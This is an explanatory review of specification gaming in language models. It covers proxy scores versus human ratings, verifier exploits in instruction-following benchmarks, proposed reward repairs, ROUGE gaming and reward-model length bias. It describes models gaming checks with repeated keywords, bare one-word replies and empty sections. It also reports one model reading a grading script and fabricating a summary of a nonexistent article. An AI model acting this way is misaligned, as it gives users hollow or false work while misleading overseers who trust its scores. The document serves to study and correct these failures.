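# Specification Gaming in Language Models and the Gap Between Proxy Scores and Human Ratings

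## Requests, proxy scores and human ratings

Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on a stated request or measure without doing what the person who set it intended. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a student who gets good homework marks by copying another student's answers and learns nothing. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do something similar when a reply meets the letter of an instruction, or earns a high mark from an automatic grader, but is of little use to the person who asked. Developers use automatic scores both to grade models and to train them. A flaw in the score can therefore make a model look better than it is, and further training can then make the model worse while the score goes up.

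### One request, taken apart

Suppose a user asks a language model to explain photosynthesis in at least 300 words, and the model repeats the eight-word sentence "Photosynthesis is how plants make food from light" 38 times. The reply has 304 words, so it passes a word-count check.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, split a prompt like this into a request, which is the task, and a constraint, which is a condition the answer must also meet. Here the request is to explain photosynthesis and the constraint is the 300 words. Neither fully expresses the person's intent. They presumably wanted to understand photosynthesis in more detail than a paragraph allows, and used the word count as a rough way to ask for that detail. They did not add "and don't repeat yourself" because hardly anyone would think to.

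The word count is a proxy, a measurable score that someone uses in place of what people want. A human rating is the score a reader gives the reply after reading it. On a scale of 1 to 10, this reply might get a 2 rather than a 1 because its sentence is true.

Yoon and colleagues gave the language model DeepSeek V4 Pro a request with the added constraint that the answer contain exactly five numbers. The model's whole reply was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". This met the constraint and earned full credit from the checking program, but three other language models judging how well it answered the request gave it an average of 2.00 out of 10. DeepSeek's answer to the same request without the constraint averaged 9.33, so the task was well within its ability.

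Models gave those quality marks, but even a person's mark doesn't fully capture the intent. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that the human evaluator believed it had grasped the object. Raters can also be rushed or want something different from what users want. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the true objective as r\*(x, y), for a prompt x and an output y, and treat it as not directly observable. Their "proxy gap" is r\* minus the proxy score.

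Calculating an actual number requires using human ratings in place of r\*. Reversing the subtraction is also convenient, because a positive number then means that outputs score higher on the proxy than in human ratings. The result is the proxy-to-human gap, which is the proxy score minus the human rating on a common scale. Converting a "pass" and a rating of "2 out of 10" to a common scale requires first deciding, say, that a rating of 6 or more counts as acceptable.

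### Three kinds of proxy

A verifier is a program that checks whether an output meets a constraint or passes a test. The word counter is one of the simplest. IFEval, a 2023 benchmark of instruction following, has 25 types of checkable instruction across 541 prompts, according to *The Compliance Gap* (2026). In mathematics, a verifier can extract the final answer from a reply and compare it with the known one. For computer code, it can run the program on inputs whose correct outputs are known. When a prompt has several constraints, the training reward that Yoon and colleagues study is the share of them that the reply meets, so two out of three earns 0.67. Verifiers cost little to run and return the same result every time, but they check only what their programmers thought to include. *The Compliance Gap* adds that an instruction such as "read each file individually" may leave no trace in the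 finished text for a verifier to check.

A reward model is a language model that developers have retrained to output a number instead of text. People first compare pairs of replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. Training then pushes the score of the chosen reply above the score of the rejected one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) derives the standard version in full. In this version, the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d is A's score minus B's. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two means 88%. Because the formula uses only the difference, adding ten to every score would change none of these probabilities, and a score of 4.2 means little without the scores of other replies. A reward model would probably lower the score for the repeated sentence, which readers dislike.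 But it also picks up incidental features of the replies people chose, including an authoritative tone and formatting, according to Wang and colleagues.

A model judge is a language model prompted to rate or compare outputs, without retraining. Lambert prints the prompt from MT-Bench, an early benchmark for chatbots. It contains a user's question and two answers, with instructions to compare the answers briefly, give a verdict of A, B or tie, and ignore the answers' order and length. The last instruction suggests that the designers expected order and length to bias the judge. Other judges, like those of Yoon and colleagues, score a single answer from 1 to 10. Changing the criteria only requires editing the prompt, but the judging model's blind spots affect its scores, and Lambert reports that judges tend to score lower than purpose-built reward models on reward-model benchmarks.

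Wang and colleagues argue that all three share a weakness, which is that each reduces a goal with many parts to one number, so outputs of very different quality can get the same number. For example, a good 304-word essay on photosynthesis and the sentence repeated 38 times get the same score from the word counter.

### Selecting and training on a score

Choosing replies by their score, unlike scoring alone, changes what people receive. There are two common ways to do this.

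Best-of-n is the simpler method. The model writes n replies to one prompt, the proxy scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The model itself doesn't change. Lambert notes that the expensive "Pro" tiers of chat services often rely on related techniques that use extra computation on a single query. How much best-of-n improves the replies depends on the proxy. If the proxy is the word counter and there are 16 replies, every reply over 300 words ties for first place, and the repeated sentence is as likely to be chosen as any of the essays. A reward model would break the tie in favor of whatever it has learned to score highly, which may or may not be the better reply.

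In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a batch of prompts, the proxy scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make higher-scoring replies more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. This cycle often repeats thousands of times. Developers call the process reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the proxy is a reward model, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) when it is a verifier. If the repeated sentence appeared a few times early in training and received full marks, the algorithm would make it more common.

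Both methods move the outputs away from what the original model would have written, and researchers usually measure this shift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For replies drawn from the optimised model, it is the average logarithm of how many times likelier each reply is under the optimised model than under the original. The divergence is zero if the two models write the same things equally often, and it grows as the optimised model produces more replies that the original would seldom have written.

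Suppose the original model answers the photosynthesis prompt with a proper essay half the time and with the repeated sentence half the time, and after training it gives the repeated sentence nine times in ten. The KL divergence is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Many researchers call this "KL distance", which is slightly imprecise because swapping the two models changes the result to 0.51. KL divergence also does not measure quality. It would still be 0.37 if the essay's share, rather than the repeated sentence's, had risen from half to nine tenths.

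*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures how strongly a model has been optimized against a proxy by its KL divergence from the original model, and plots simulated human ratings against this divergence. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence depends only on n and is given by ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 nats for 16 replies and 5.9 for 1,000. In reinforcement learning it has to be estimated from samples, and developers often subtract a multiple of it from the reward to keep the model from drifting too far from the original.

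The underlying concern is Goodhart's law, an adage named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it. The adage doesn't specify a mechanism, and several can produce the effect.

### Where the idea came from

The best-known case of specification gaming does not involve a language model. In 2016 OpenAI was training agents, programs that learn by trial and error, on a video game called CoastRunners. Players understand that the goal is to finish a boat race, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress round the course. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, reports that the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing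 each pass for when they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players without needing to finish the race.

Clark and Amodei admit that they had assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing, so they had put the game into an internal benchmark. They concluded that it is often difficult or infeasible to capture exactly what one wants an agent to do, so developers fall back on "imperfect but easily measured proxies".

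A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), from DeepMind, built the same split into a set of tests. Each small simulated world had a reward, which the agent learned from, and a performance function, which the agent never saw and which measured whether it behaved as the designers intended. "Reward gaming" was one of the problems the tests covered. In work on language models, human ratings serve roughly the same purpose as that hidden function, and they serve it best when they were not used in training.

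In April 2018, DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna merged scattered lists of examples into one public spreadsheet with 30 entries and invited people to send more. A few dozen loopholes listed together looked like a general problem, even though each one looked easy to close by itself. The collection had grown to about 60 examples by 2020, when a DeepMind post spread the term "specification gaming".

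That post defines specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one example, an agent was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent flipped the block over instead. Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification, not the learning algorithm, which had worked correctly. They point out that the same inventiveness is welcome when the specification is right, as when DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 against Lee Sedol. They also concede that no objective test separates an exploit from a clever solution, and people still argue over particular cases.

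### Two names, and two places where gaming occurs

"Reward hacking" is the more common name today, and researchers use it in two ways. Some reserve it for a model that exploits its reward during reinforcement learning. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) point out in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* that others apply it to any exploitation of a score, including by a model that has finished training. Wang and colleagues list other near-synonyms, including "reward gaming" and "reward overoptimization". It is least confusing to keep "reward hacking" for the gaming of a training reward and use "specification gaming" as the general term. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues count an action as gaming if the model's developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on an evaluation function, so a bad answer with a low score does not count.

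Their own experiments concern deployment, after training has ended and rewards no longer update the model's weights. In one, the model had to complete several tasks, each described in its own file, but one of the files was empty. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 opened the grading script, which checked only that every task had an answer in the right format, and then made up a summary of an article that did not exist. This behavior may well have come from earlier training, but outsiders rarely have the records to show it.

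The damage also depends on where the gaming happens, because gaming in training can alter the model that everyone then uses, while gaming in deployment spoils the task at hand.

### What a measurement has to answer

Back to photosynthesis, with 100 replies this time. The word counter passes 90 of them. Readers find 63 acceptable, all from among those 90.

The gap in percent acceptable is 90 minus 63, or 27 points. Another measure is the false-pass rate, which is the 27 bad passes divided by the 90 passes, or 30%.

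The figure of 27 does not measure how often gaming occurs. Suppose 21 of the 27 essays are ordinary bad essays, muddled or wrong about chlorophyll, and the other 6 repeat a sentence to reach the word count. The exploit rate is then 6 in 100, though people could disagree about how to classify an essay that reaches 300 words with filler. If the model is weak at the task, the gap can be large even when there is very little gaming.

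The exploit rate doesn't measure how much harm each exploit does. A rate of 6% could describe six responses that each briefly annoy a reader by repeating a sentence about photosynthesis, or six invented article summaries filed among a company's real ones, which could do much more harm.

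## Repetition, bare keywords and empty answers in program-checked instructions

When a program grades models only on whether they met a constraint, the models produce replies much like the made-up one that repeats a sentence about photosynthesis 38 times. Such a reply is a literal-compliance exploit, meaning that it satisfies the wording of a request but not its purpose. Most documented cases come from two benchmarks, IFEval and IFBench, and from training data built the same way.

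### How the benchmarks build and check a prompt

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduces IFEval, a test designed to avoid both human raters, who are slow and expensive, and model judges, which can be wrong. It uses only instructions that a short program can check, such as "write in more than 400 words". The researchers made each prompt by randomly appending one to three of these instructions to a base request. A language model then removed illogical prompts (such as a request for five paragraphs in under 20 words) and reworded the rest, and the researchers checked every prompt by hand. In one prompt, the model must say who built the first artificial ice rink, and where and when, in fewer than 487 words.

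Zhou and colleagues worried mainly that the checking function would be too harsh. If the instruction is to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that line in bold, the asterisks make a plain text match fail. So they added a loose score, which checks eight versions of the response (without asterisks, without its first line, without its last line and so on) and gives credit if any of them passes. They concede that the loose score will sometimes pass a response that broke the instruction. For both scores, the function's only inputs are the response and the instruction, so it can't check whether the response answers the request. The one-word reply "ice" would get full marks on the question about the rink because it has fewer than 487 words.

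By 2025 many models scored above 80% on IFEval, including some with only two billion parameters. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) concluded that most models had overfitted to its 25 instruction types. They wrote 58 harder constraints for a new benchmark, IFBench. Its 300 prompts combine these constraints with requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. A response might have to contain an exact number of numbers, end every sentence with an emoji, or use words that start with successive letters of the alphabet. People checked each pairing to make sure a model could meet the constraint and still do the task. The team also released IFTrain, a set of 29 more constraints meant for reinforcement learning, where the checker's result becomes the reward.

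Other developers have used IFEval's own checker as a reward. *AM-Thinking-v1* (Ji, Tian and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the checker's input. The user asks for tips on managing stress during a pandemic, in at least three bullet points and under 100 words. The checker receives the names of two constraint types and the numbers 3 and 100, and returns true or false for each constraint. It receives nothing about stress, so three bullets of one word each would get the full reward.

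The easiest way to cheat depends on the constraint. A model can most easily meet a maximum length, or a ban on commas or repeated words, by writing almost nothing. A minimum length or a required keyword requires more text, which the model can produce by repeating itself. With a format constraint, the model can print the markers and leave out the content that should go between them.

### What the exploits look like

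In a long example from Pyatkin and colleagues, the request is a word problem about how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit. The response must contain at least 972 words, use "interview" at least five times, include four other keywords ("call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder") and highlight at least six passages. The model wrote "call implement physical shoulder interview interview" in bold over and over, with nothing about flowers or prices. Repeating that six-word phrase 162 times would give exactly 972 words.

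Short replies that game the checks are just as common as long ones. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was told to write a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911–1912 revolution without using any word more than four times. It replied "China". Another prompt asked how many whole-number solutions an equation has and required quotations nested three deep. The reply was ascending numbers wrapped in alternating single and double quotation marks, which ran past 400 and never answered the question. Both replies received the maximum reward of 1.0.

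Yoon and colleagues found a third variety, in which a model only lists the topics it was asked about. When asked to define preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, with "!?!?" in place of bullet points, their trained model printed the four words with "!?!?" before each, without defining them.

*IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the observed exploits into four patterns. The model copies a placeholder (the word "title" in double angle brackets) instead of writing a title; fills a list with dummy entries; repeats something trivial, such as "p p p", to reach a count; or copies section markers with no sections under them.

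### Strong models do it too

Strong models can do this too, not just small models in the middle of a training run. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a five-number reply that scored far below its answer to the same request without the constraint.

Yoon and colleagues ran the same comparison across a set of frontier models on IFBench. They recorded whether each reply met the constraints and measured how well it answered the request by averaging marks from GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every model tested both with and without the constraint did well when given the request alone. Adding the constraint lowered quality, and the models with the highest constraint scores had the largest drops. A ranking by constraint satisfaction therefore tends to put the models with the worst answers near the top. According to Yoon and colleagues, Artificial Analysis, a widely used site for comparing models,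 measures instruction following by IFBench's constraint score alone.

Models from different companies differ in many ways, so a correlation across them doesn't establish the cause. The OLMo 3 family allows a closer comparison because its developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The earlier checkpoint in each pair had gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. In all three pairs, the later checkpoint met more constraints but answered the requests less well. However, OLMo 3's reinforcement learning also covered other tasks, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint checker.

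### Training on the checker alone

Yoon and colleagues trained models in five settings: Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without a "thinking" mode in which the model reasons before it answers, and Tülu 3 8B. They used 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each and rewarded the models for the share of constraints met. On IFBench, average constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, but average quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10, with a drop in every setting. Word-level constraints, which the original models found hardest, showed the largest gain in constraint satisfaction and the largest loss of quality, and replies to prompts with these constraints became much shorter.

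Some of that loss might come from the constraint itself rather than from gaming. The judge received the request without the constraint, so it would mark down an awkward answer even if the constraint had made awkwardness unavoidable. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a one-sentence summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet, a rule that keeps any summary from being very good.

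Yoon and colleagues also report that quality fell by an average of 2.05 points on prompts where the original model failed the checker and the trained model passed. The definitions of musical forms belong to this group. The original model wrote a real definition of each, ignored the "!?!?" and got 5, while the trained model got 1. Having to meet the constraint could explain part of this drop. It can't explain the drop of 1.26 points on prompts where both models passed, because there the original model had already met the constraint with a better answer. For one of these prompts, the task was to explain what a piece of code does without using any word more than five times. The original model explained it in three sentences, passed, and scored 7. The trained model's whole reply was "config", which also passed but scored 1.

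Nearly all the quality ratings in this research came from model judges, which have weaknesses. Answer length, which can be measured without a judge, supports the same conclusion. Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain and had it answer 200 held-out prompts every ten steps. The median answer fell from 114 words at the start to 28.5 at step 180, when the reward had levelled off at its maximum, and to 18 at step 390. Answers that scored at least 0.8 with fewer than 30 words made up 28.5% of the total at step 180 and 38% at step 390, when their share was still rising.

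By step 390 the transcripts also included section headings with nothing under them and long repetitions of a single phrase. The median length can therefore fall even when a few answers are very long and empty.

### What the reward leaves out

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to identify what the checker misses. Write x for the request, c for the constraint and y for a reply. A good model should favour replies that are probable given both the request and the constraint, and Bayes' rule splits that probability up:

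p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) × p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The denominator doesn't involve y, so it is the same for every reply and makes no difference to which one is best. Taking logarithms, the best reply is the one that maximises

log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x)

The first term covers whether the reply meets the constraint, and the reward uses the checker's verdict as a proxy for it. The second term is the probability of the reply given the request without the constraint, and the reward includes no proxy for it. "Config" and the three-sentence explanation both pass the checker, so they tie on the first term and only the second can separate them.

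Yoon and colleagues measure the second term using the model as it was before reinforcement learning. They show it the request without the constraint and compute the average log-probability that it gives to each token (a word or part of a word) of the reply. One request was to explain relativistic speed, with an emoji after every sentence. The original reply averaged −1.25 per token, which corresponds to a typical token probability of e^−1.25, or 29%. The reply after checker training averaged −5.05, or 0.6%. The judge gave the original reply a 5 and the later one a 2. For Qwen3-1.7B across all of IFBench, the average fell from −1.50 to −5.91.

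Averaging departs from the derivation, where log p(y | x) is a sum over all the tokens. A sum favours short replies. Forty tokens at −1 each add up to −40, while a single very improbable token might contribute only −10, so the formula as derived could score "config" above the explanation. Dividing by length removes that bias, but the result is a practical stand-in for the missing term. A high average also shows only that the reply was predictable under the original model, and predictable text is not always good.

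### Rewarding likelihood produces repetition

The obvious repair is to add the missing term to the reward. Yoon and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-1.7B. They gave any reply that met at least one constraint a bonus of 0.1 × e^ℓ, where ℓ is the average log-probability per token, so the bonus could not exceed 0.1.

The average log-probability rose as expected, from −1.50 to −0.68, but quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91, below the 2.16 reached under the checker alone. Mean length rose from 485 to 1,677 tokens. The share of unique two-token sequences dropped from 0.713 to 0.177, which means the model was repeating itself.

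Repetition raises the score here because once a phrase has appeared several times in a row, a language model gives each token of the next repeat a probability close to 1, whose logarithm is close to 0. If a reply opens with 60 ordinary tokens with log-probabilities of −1.5 each and then repeats a phrase for 240 tokens at −0.1 each, the average over all 300 tokens is (−90 − 24)/300 = −0.38, compared with −1.5 for the opening alone. Each further repeat improves the score but adds nothing for the reader.

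The bonus is tiny compared with the checker reward, which can be as high as 1. It is 0.1 × e^−1.50, or about 0.02, at the original average and about 0.05 at the final average. It can still affect training because GRPO, the algorithm used here, scores each reply against the other replies to the same prompt. If all of them pass the checker, only the bonus distinguishes them.

The repair caused this degenerate repetition, and no constraint required a particular length. In the flower-shop reply, by contrast, the model repeated keywords because a constraint required 972 words.

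### CALIF: a bonus with a floor and a ceiling

Yoon and colleagues propose CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), which rewards a reply for being about as probable as the original model's own answers, but not for being more probable. Before training, the original model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraint and once without. CALIF then computes each answer's average log-probability given the request alone. The constrained answer's value is the floor, ℓ₀, and the unconstrained answer's value is the ceiling, ℓ₁. During training, the reward depends on where a new reply's average log-probability falls relative to these two values.

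| Average log-probability of the reply | Reward | Example with ℓ₀ = −1.8 and ℓ₁ = −1.0, all constraints met |
|---|---|---|
| Below ℓ₀ | Checker reward only | −5.0 earns 1.0 |
| From ℓ₀ to ℓ₁ | Checker reward plus 0.1, if at least one constraint is met | −1.4 earns 1.1 |
| Above ℓ₁ | Zero, whatever the checker's verdict | −0.4 earns 0 |

Replies made of bare keywords usually fall below the floor, so they get the checker reward but not the bonus. Repetitive replies usually exceed the ceiling and get nothing. Because the floor and ceiling both depend on sampled answers, the floor is sometimes higher than the ceiling. In that case, replies up to ℓ₁ get the checker reward and the rest get zero.

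Across the five settings, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction from 26.98% to 34.64%, and quality ended at 4.59, slightly higher than before training. Where the original model had failed the checker and the trained one passed, quality fell by 0.28 points instead of 2.05. Where both passed, quality was unchanged (+0.01). GPT-5.6 Sol also compared CALIF's replies with those from checker-only training in 1,500 pairs, judging each pair in both orders. It chose CALIF's reply in 1,065 pairs and the other in 222, and gave no consistent verdict in 213.

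However, CALIF keeps less than half of the gain in constraint satisfaction, 7.66 points out of 17.95. Part of the lost gain was presumably worthless, because it came from replies like "config". Three other benchmarks, whose written grading criteria include the substance of the answer, support this interpretation. On these, CALIF improved on the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while checker-only training did so in 14.

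Removing either bound on Qwen3-1.7B brought a failure back. With both bounds, quality was 4.01 and replies were 550 tokens long. Without the floor, quality fell to 2.16 and replies shrank to 106 tokens. Without the ceiling, quality fell to 3.51 and replies grew to 780 tokens.

A KL penalty is a standard way to keep a model close to its starting point, so a stronger penalty might have worked as well as CALIF. Yoon and colleagues tried seven strengths from 0 to 0.05. At 0.05, quality returned to the original 3.98, but constraint satisfaction was 23.00%, hardly above the original 22.22%. CALIF reached 28.78% at about the same quality. A KL penalty discourages every departure from the original model, including the changes needed to satisfy a hard constraint. Guo and colleagues also found that a KL penalty didn't prevent gaming in their runs.

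CALIF assumes that the original model already answers the request well. If the original model's unconstrained answers are poor, the ceiling ties the trained model to them. CALIF is appealing because it needs no judge or reward model during training, only one extra pass through a model that most training setups already keep in memory.

### Repairs that assess the answer

Other repairs have a second model assess the reply. Pyatkin and colleagues combine the checker's reward, V, with a score from a reward model. If V is above zero, the total is V + 1 when the reward model's score is over 7, and V − 0.5 otherwise. A reply that fails the checker gets no adjustment. They chose 7 because it was close to that reward model's average score, and the threshold has no meaning for any other model.

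With the checker alone, their version of Tülu 3 8B rose from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench but fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a model judge compares general chat replies. With the bonus, it scored 30 on IFBench and 31.6 on AlpacaEval 2. The bonus restored most of the lost chat quality but erased about three quarters of the IFBench gain.

Guo and colleagues use a stricter rule, rewarding a reply only if it passes all the constraint checks and a further check called IntentCheck. In IntentCheck, a model judge (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in most runs) infers what the user wanted and returns 1 if the reply fully delivers it and 0 otherwise, so "config" would earn no reward. Training Qwen2.5-7B this way raised its IFEval score from 72.64% to 83.73%, while its average across 12 general benchmarks barely changed.

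They also built a separate test for exploits, which they call trip wires. Each trip wire is a prompt that tempts a model to cheat, paired with a list of patterns that would show it had done so. In the blog-title prompt, for example, a reply that contains the literal placeholder sets off the trap. The hack rate is the share of these prompts on which the reply matches at least one pattern. IntentCheck lowered the rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. In a run that used only rule-based scripts, the rate peaked at 65.74%.

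The prompts are meant to tempt the model, so these figures don't estimate how often it cheats in ordinary use. They also don't count new kinds of exploits, which would not match the listed patterns. They are useful for comparing training methods. Guo and colleagues keep the traps out of the reward because a model trained on them could learn to avoid the listed patterns and cheat in some other way. Without IntentCheck, a model reached 90.0% on IFEval with a high hack rate, which would have looked like a success from the benchmark score alone.

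Goldstein and colleagues changed the task in LIFT, where the model drafts a document on a topic, usually from an outline, and most constraints apply to a single section. For example, one section of a document on the Ice Hockey World Championships must be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times, and trace the event back to its first official edition. Programs check the first two constraints and a model judge checks the third, so part of the requested content counts as a constraint like any other. Following the outline makes up 10% of the score.

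When they trained the same Qwen2.5-7B on LIFT's training set, the median answer stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and no answer that scored at least 0.8 had fewer than 30 words. Drafting a document takes more words than answering a typical IFTrain prompt, which partly explains the contrast. They therefore also trained on an IFEval-style version without outlines and saw no collapse there either, although the topics still differed from IFTrain's.

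Gains on one benchmark mostly did not carry over to others. LIFT training raised scores by 39.9 points on LIFT's own benchmark, 0.8 on IFBench, and less than one point on each of two outside benchmarks, AdvancedIF and ComplexBench. IFTrain raised scores by 16.0 points on IFBench but lowered them by 1.8 on AdvancedIF and 0.8 on ComplexBench. The differences between the two methods on the outside benchmarks are small but favour LIFT.

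Goldstein and colleagues write that a response with perfect formatting and no meaningful document scores close to zero, but their formula can give such a response a higher score. The 90% share averages the program-checked constraints together with the judged ones. If a task has no outline and two constraints of each kind, a reply that meets only the program-checked ones earns 0.5. Only a reply with content can earn the other half of the reward.

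The judge is also lenient. People labelled 305 of its cases and rejected 78. The judge accepted 45 of those 78 when given only the relevant section, and 68 when given the whole document.

*VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) similarly combines code that checks length, format and keywords with a reasoning model that judges style and content. Training an earlier checkpoint of Tülu 3 this way raised its AlpacaEval 2 score from 7.9 to 22.0. That checkpoint had a lot of room to improve, so the result isn't directly comparable with the fall that Pyatkin and colleagues saw, but it does show that training on constraints need not damage chat quality.

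To compare these rewards in a simple case, suppose a prompt has one checkable constraint and, for LIFT, one content requirement, with no outline. Assume that every judge and reward model is correct, and that under CALIF the full answers fall between the two bounds and the bare answer falls below the floor.

| Reward | Full answer, constraint met | Bare answer, constraint met | Full answer, constraint missed |
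|---|---|---|---|
| Checker alone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| CALIF (Yoon and colleagues) | 1.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward-model bonus (Pyatkin and colleagues) | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| IntentCheck (Guo and colleagues) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| LIFT (Goldstein and colleagues) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Every repair gives the highest score to a full answer that meets the constraint. But under CALIF and the reward-model bonus, a bare answer that passes still scores higher than a full answer that misses the constraint. When the model almost never meets a constraint in a full answer, the top-scoring reply in a batch may well be a bare one, and training will then make bare replies more common. IntentCheck avoids this by giving zero to both bare answers and full answers that miss the constraint, but this leaves the model with nothing to learn from on that prompt.

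Benchmarks can apply a similar rule without any training. The evaluation in *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, treats being coherent and using the right language as unstated instructions. A response that is incoherent or repeats itself excessively scores zero, however many explicit constraints it meets.

### Warning signs in the text

Several of these exploits leave traces that a short script can pick up, without a judge. Someone running a benchmark or a training job could watch for the following:

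- Answers get much shorter while the score rises. The thing to plot is the median length on a fixed set of held-out prompts, next to the reward. In the IFTrain run, the median fell by three quarters over the first 180 steps.
- Very short answers get high scores. Goldstein and colleagues' cut-offs, under 30 words and a score of at least 0.8, are a sensible starting point for prompts that call for an explanation or a draft.
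- Few word pairs are unique. The measure is the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number. The photosynthesis reply has 304 words and so 303 pairs, but only 8 different ones, which gives 0.03. Longer texts score lower even when they are well written, so it's best to compare passages of equal length, such as the first 200 words.
- The reply consists mostly of material from the constraint, such as the required keywords, a copied placeholder or the instruction itself.
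- The original model finds the reply much less or much more probable, given the request alone, than its own answers. Bare keywords fall on the low side and repetition on the high side. Ji and colleagues screen the replies they train on in a similar way, discarding those that a model finds too improbable and, with a separate filter, those that repeat a phrase back to back.
- The same model gives a far better answer when the constraint is removed. This takes a reader or a judge, but it separates gaming from plain inability better than the other signs do.

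All of these automatic checks produce false alarms. One IFBench constraint requires the model to choose from a list of options without explanation, so a one-word answer is correct. An IFTrain constraint requires it to repeat the request several times. Someone therefore needs to read a flagged reply before counting it as an exploit. The checks can also miss exploits, since 300 words of fluent padding about photosynthesis would have a normal length and varied word pairs, and could easily pass them all.

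## Gaming of overlap metrics, reward models and model judges

Developers have treated overlap with a human-written text, reward model scores and model judges' verdicts as direct estimates of a reply's quality, which a word count is not meant to measure. All three can rise while human ratings stay flat or fall. Exploits of these proxies are harder to spot than a one-word reply like "config", because the outputs usually look like real answers.

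### ROUGE and the unreadable summaries

ROUGE is a family of scores that compare a machine's summary with a reference summary by a person. ROUGE-1 counts the words they share, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Take this pair:

- Reference: The council closed the bridge on Monday.
- Summary: On Monday the bridge closed the council.

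All seven words in the summary match the reference, so ROUGE-1 is 100%, although the summary is nonsense. ROUGE-2 is 67%, because four of the six word pairs match. ROUGE-L is 43%, because the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both has three words ("the", "closed", "the"). An accurate paraphrase, "Officials shut the crossing at the start of the week", gets only 24% on ROUGE-1, because it shares only two uses of "the" with the reference.

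Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a summariser on CNN and Daily Mail news articles in three ways. One version learned to predict the next word of human-written summaries, another used reinforcement learning with ROUGE-L as the reward, and a third combined the two. For 100 articles, five online workers rated each summary from 1 to 10 without knowing which version had produced it.

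| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The version with the best ROUGE scores got the worst ratings on both questions. Its summaries tended to end in short, broken sentences. Its summary of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button ended with "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." but scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, against 41.58 for the version trained only to predict the next word. Changing the metric didn't help much. When Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

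Combining the two objectives fixed the readability problem and kept some of the ROUGE gain. This method rewarded the model for assigning high probability to the human-written summary, which repetition does not increase. The likelihood bonus that made a small Qwen model repeat itself rewarded high probability for the model's own output.

The problem was visible only because the study included human ratings. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) points out that ROUGE's flaws probably get worse when the same score is used as both the reward and the evaluation. Researchers have since switched to model judges, which don't need a reference text, for much of the evaluation of open-ended text, but the same problem can occur when a model judge is used for both.

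### Why reward models favour long answers

People often prefer the longer of two answers, sometimes for good reason, and a reward model can turn a slight preference into a strong one. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied this with WebGPT, a set of long-form answers with human preference labels. The longer answer won only 55.7% of the comparisons, but when the paper's reward model scored eight answers to the same question, its scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length.

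To find out why, they tracked the reward model's confidence on each training pair. On most pairs it stayed close to zero, so the model had learned very little about which answer was better. The longer answer had won in most of the pairs it got confidently right, and the shorter answer had won in most of the pairs it got confidently wrong. Length was apparently one of the few features the model could easily learn from this data.

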